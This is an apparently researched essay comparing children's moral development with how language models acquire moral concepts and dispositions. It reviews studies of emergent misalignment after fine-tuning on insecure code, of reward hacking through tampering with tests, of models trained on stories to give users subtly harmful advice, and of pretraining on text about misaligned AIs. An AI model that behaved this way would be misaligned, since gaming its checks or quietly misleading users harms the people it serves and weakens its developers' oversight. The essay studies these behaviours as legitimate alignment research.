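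In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for finer distinctions in 14 models from the Llama, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, half of which had only been pretrained. They gave the models short descriptions of breaches of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each kind of breach, they averaged the network's internal activity and subtracted the average for a contrasting set, which gave a direction for that kind. These directions also separated Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. They were already present after pretraining. Adding one of them to a model's activity shifted its moral answers in the expected way.

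Following Turiel, the researchers used breaches of social convention as one of the contrasting sets. However, separate directions show only that a model represents the two kinds of scene differently, not that it would call hitting wrong in a school that allowed it. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) adds that, in dilemmas, models' internal activity mostly represents the conflict rather than a verdict on it.

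The reasons a chatbot gives are weaker evidence than its internal activity. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) argues that post-training rewards talk of rights and universal principles, so models produce answers typical of Kohlberg's two highest stages whether or not they have those principles. That objection doesn't apply to results from models that had only been pretrained, because nobody had yet rewarded them for sounding principled.

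As far as anyone knows, a pretrained network has never cared about anyone's pain, yet it acquires many of the distinctions that moral knowledge requires. So not every learner needs moral motivation to learn moral concepts, though children still might. The network learned from people who do care, and it had more of their accounts of cruelty than a child could hear in a lifetime. Its position resembles the one Cleckley attributed to psychopathic people, whose knowledge he thought was second-hand.

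### How text can pass on dispositions

Text may also affect what a model does. Pope suggested on AXRP that part of a person's values lies in which plans occur to them. Someone asked how to get a woman out of a burning building will think of calling the fire brigade, not of causing an explosion that throws her body clear. People who don't want the woman to die rarely write down the explosion plan, so a network that predicts their writing well will tend to produce the fire brigade plan. When a predictor is continuing a decent person's text, predicting what that person would do next and producing it are nearly the same operation.

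That condition matters because the network has also learned to continue text written by liars and bullies. Researchers call a consistent set of traits, values and style a persona. According to the persona selection model, a hypothesis that several of these experiments draw on, pretraining teaches a network many personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether stories about people change how an AI assistant behaves. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories, none of which contained an AI. In 100 of them, someone insults a helpful character, who then starts giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. When trained only on harmless stories, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations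 with a rude user. The model Kimi-K2.6 showed a similar pattern, though it sometimes gave harmful advice even when trained without the stories about harmful advice.

In a second experiment, a character helped competently with spreadsheets, but the narrator hinted through her body language that she disliked them. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6 chose spreadsheet tasks less often. The same story therefore gave the model both a fact about a character and a preference of its own, as shared experience requires. But the stories appeared in the training data as the assistant's own replies, which may have made the assistant easier to influence. Models also took on more from characters who resembled the assistant, such as polite and helpful ones. This selectivity may be the nearest parallel in a network to the way a child can read about a villain without becoming much more likely to turn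 into one.

### Stated values and chosen actions

If moral knowledge and motivation were inseparable in language models, the values they state should match the actions they choose. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B and a 70B version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model was asked whether it agreed with 56 values, such as honesty and social power, in 132 settings that combined a country with a topic. Separately, it chose between two described actions, one expressing the value and one going against it.

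The two answers conflicted in 14.3% (GPT-4o) to 19.2% (GPT-3.5-turbo) of cases. Shen and colleagues call the gap alarming, partly because of the models' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and here measure how well the answers matched on values the models rejected. GPT-4o-mini scored best at 0.56 and GPT-3.5-turbo worst at 0.18. But the models rejected few values, so random answers would score only about 0.3. In 1,385 of its 1,421 conflicts, GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it, which looks more like a response bias than weak motivation.

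Some of the conflicts may not be real. In one, a model rejected social power at work but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines, which all team managers have to do, whatever they think of power.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into questions with four possible actions, each expressing a different value. Ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and 47 people answered these questions and a standard values questionnaire. The correlation between stated and chosen values was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Each correlation is based on only ten values, so the difference between them means little.

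So language models may be no less consistent than people, but they are far more like one another. The ten models' choices correlated at 0.99 or above, whereas some pairs of people had nearly opposite priorities. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 wrote all the options, and perhaps some options read like good advice to every model.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) objects that such tests mention the value in the question and offer fixed choices, unlike open conversation. A more basic problem is that choosing a described action is still answering a question, as it was for the children who favoured missing a birthday party that nobody had asked them to miss. These studies are evidence against a tight link between two kinds of answer, but they provide little evidence about whether a model would act on its judgement.

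### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Betley and colleagues (2025) found what looks like a much tighter link. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant gave users code with security holes and didn't tell them. When asked unrelated questions, the model sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment, "misaligned" being the usual term for AI conduct that goes against what its developers or users intend. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that such answers made up about 20% of responses to eight selected questions but only 6% of responses to 48 preregistered ones.

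The spread of bad conduct from coding to other areas suggests that training changed something more general than a coding habit, such as which persona the assistant resembles. If a model's good conduct were a collection of separate habits, a bad habit in coding should leave the others unchanged. A programmer who hides faults from a customer is probably dishonest elsewhere too, and a network that has learned which traits go together in people could change its own conduct to match. On this reading, moral knowledge helps determine how far a new disposition spreads.

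Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, whose rate of deception rose by 23.1 percentage points. They also trained 12 openly available models twice each, on secure and on insecure code. One prompt began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with a threat at gunpoint after training on insecure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became reliably misaligned, while three other models became misaligned in one run but not the other.

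The affected models had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, before the wider change appeared. They learned a skill quickly and a disposition slowly from the same examples, which counts against joint timing and for shared experience. But the skill was writing insecure code, not moral knowledge. The researchers also dated the change from when it became statistically significant, so a gradual change would seem to start later than it did.

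Other replications also suggest that the effect is real but unreliable:

- *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models and found that susceptibility varied widely. It was lowest in the two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B. All eight became less coherent, and two lost enough ability that some of their apparent misalignment could be general damage.
- In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost at once, but this turned out to be largely an effect of how long the answers in the training data were.
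- *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models in which well under 1% of answers were misaligned.

Where the effect occurs, it seems to draw on what a model learned earlier. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict how misaligned its answer to each question would be afterwards.

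#### Learning to cheat for a reward

A model trained with rewards may learn to score well without doing the task, for example by tampering with the test that checks its code. This is called reward hacking, and it resembles a child learning that cheating works. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports that GPT-4o showed no misalignment on the main measure after fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking, although an internal feature associated with toxic characters became more active.

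In that experiment the model copied examples of cheating. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models found the cheats themselves through reinforcement, and this did make them more misaligned across four or five training runs in each setting. The researchers then compared two remedies. In one, called inoculation prompting, they told the model during training that the cheat was acceptable there, which reduced the spread of misalignment. A boy who knocks down a tower as part of a game doesn't learn to be a bully, and what a model learns from an act may similarly depend on how the act is described. Hoffman also thought that what a child learns from an act depends in large part on the explanation that goes with it.

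The other remedy was to train the model on invented documents before it learned to cheat. The documents were meant to change its beliefs so that cheating would not spread to other conduct. The model's answers came to reflect the new beliefs, but learning to cheat still made it more misaligned. This counts against shared experience for that kind of lesson, because the lesson changed what the model said but not how its conduct developed. Documents did steer later learning when they taught a new association rather than having to override an old one.

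None of these experiments settles whether moral concepts and moral motivation are inseparable, because a misaligned model may still be able to tell right from wrong. GPT-4o's truthfulness score worsened by 19.5 points after training on insecure code, but the model could have been stating falsehoods that it represented internally as false. Researchers would need to ask the altered models whether their own conduct was wrong and check the replies against the models' internal activity.

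### Whether values have to come early

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether pretraining on text about AI systems affects how a model behaves as an AI assistant. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and varied only the material about AI. For one model they added documents in which AIs behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and for another they added documents in which AIs behaved well. In each case the added documents made up about 1% of the total. The researchers then asked each model, as an AI assistant, to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in 4,174 scenarios. The extra documents covered situations like those in the first column of the table but not those in the second.

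| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

After identical post-training and an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the last model still chose badly less often than the ordinary one (9% of the time, compared with 34%). The documents taught the models what AIs do and also changed what the models did, as we would expect if both come from shared experience. Models don't simply become what they read, though, because the extra stories about bad AIs made no difference in situations the stories hadn't covered. The good stories also came with about 2,800 documents for each covered scenario, which is close to coaching the model for the test,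 but the results in the second column show that the effect carried over to scenarios that weren't covered.

Timing made little difference. When Tice and colleagues held back the good documents until the last 1% of training and used about a tenth as many, 15.2% of the post-trained model's choices were misaligned, compared with 13.2% when the documents were spread throughout. Each figure came from a single training run, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On this evidence, a network can acquire the disposition after nearly all its knowledge, so the two don't have to be acquired together.

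Minder and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They had another model write short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents, following a written constitution of values. Each document would show what the world is like, and the comment on it would show what the assistant values. No other experiment on networks comes as close to deliberately building shared experience. The main models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. Some were trained with the comments throughout, others only near the end.

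Models with early comments followed the constitution better. They ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others put learning and creativity first. In moral dilemmas that training hadn't targeted, they made risky choices 19 percentage points less often than models with late comments. The difference was about 4 points in a smaller model trained on less text. Late comments worked at least as well for resisting users who try to trick a model into harmful answers.

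Models with early comments learned each document and its comment together, while those with late comments had already learned the documents. So the benefit could come from learning values early or from learning them alongside the facts. One smaller test supports the second explanation. When the researchers stopped a 1.7-billion-parameter model from learning the harmful documents but still trained it on the comments, it followed the constitution hardly better than a model without comments. The model seems to have learned values poorly when it hadn't learned what they were about. That would fit shard theory, in which a learner builds values from concepts it already has, but it is one result from a small model.

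The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. Adding examples late in training could be enough for a network to identify the approved answer in a familiar kind of scenario, but not to change its priorities in an unfamiliar one. Neither team repeated its main runs often enough to rule out chance.

Minder and colleagues also found that the early comments improved choices in the dilemmas only if the post-training conversations contained similar reflections. Otherwise, the model had apparently learned the values of one character among many, but the assistant did not act on them. This is a fairly clear case of a network representing values that don't govern its behavior.

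### Where a child and a network differ

Roland Aydin and colleagues take the comparison with children furthest. In *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), they propose raising a model "much like a child", with its training text arranged as one first-person life. Aydin also worked on the study of early comments, which partly tests the idea. *Formal Raising* (2026) objects that developers would still have no way to inspect the values such a model had learned.

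Pope's case for the comparison doesn't need the two histories to match in detail. He thinks training produces a learner's values but doesn't copy the training signal into them. GPT-4, for example, doesn't have the goal of minimising its prediction loss. He also argues that nobody can fully state what humans value, so if we want an AI to share our values, including the parts we would forget to list, it is safer to reproduce the process that formed them. He compares this to having a second painter copy a painting by hand. A photograph captures the colours more exactly, but the painter may reproduce the texture without knowing that it mattered.

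Byrnes gives the strongest reply in *Neuroscience of Human Social Instincts* (2024) and *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He agrees that much of the brain learns from scratch, but he thinks our genes also build specific circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that make other people's suffering and approval matter to us. A similar learner without those circuits could understand people very well without caring about them. He thinks language models seem considerate because pretraining turns the text they observe directly into behaviour. By contrast, a child who hears a rude remark learns to expect such remarks, but that alone doesn't make her say them.

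The experiments partly support both Byrnes and Pope. Models pick up conduct from stories, as Byrnes would expect, and reward can weaken good conduct, as his view also implies. But children imitate too, and three-year-olds sometimes insist on a way of doing things after seeing it once. Pope's argument is most vulnerable where he calls for reproducing the process that formed human values, because that process includes inborn social rewards and no standard training method does. A developer can reward kind answers, but that is closer to giving a toddler a toy for helping than to making her care when someone cries.

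#### Caregivers, bodies and amounts of data

A child depends on particular people for years. In Kochanska's studies, toddlers with responsive mothers were more willing to adopt their mothers' rules. A network has no lasting relationship with the people who rate its answers, and their disapproval doesn't threaten anything it needs. The models that took on more from characters like the assistant did so because of the resemblance, not because of any attachment to the characters.

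Networks also learn about pain without having bodies. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that pretrained models represent emotion in a text as well as post-trained ones do, even in passages without emotional keywords. This ability resembles cognitive empathy. The finding doesn't show that anything in the network responds to pain as something bad, which is what *w* stood for in the calculation about the toy.

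Networks also learn from far more language than children do. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of language, estimate that a 13-year-old has encountered fewer than 100 million words. Tice and colleagues trained their models on several thousand times as much, and those models are small by current standards. A child makes up for some of the difference with what she sees, touches and causes. So even if a network can learn from text alone that cruelty is wrong, an indifferent child might not be able to learn it from the talk she hears.

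For these reasons, a network may acquire things in a similar order to children but by different means. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) makes this point about learning curves in general, and recommends changing the training to see whether development changes as a theory predicts. The experiments with early and late values changed the training, but they were designed to improve AI systems, and there are no matching data from children.

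#### What could count as caring

A test of moral motivation should require giving something up. A network has no possessions, such as a child's stickers, so the nearest equivalent may be forgoing a behavior that past rewards have strengthened. Researchers could take a model that reliably identifies a certain trick as cheating, train it on tasks where the trick raises its score, and see whether it still avoids the trick when no instruction forbids it.

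Even then, researchers would have to rule out that the network had learned only to avoid the tricks that testers look for. Measuring its internal activity could help, if changing the relevant activity also changed its conduct. Yu and colleagues showed such an effect for moral answers, but a harder test is whether it holds for conduct in a task that rewards wrongdoing. This evidence could show whether a moral judgement influences what the network does, though not that the network feels anything. Such an influence is also most of what psychologists can establish about a toddler who leaves a forbidden toy alone.
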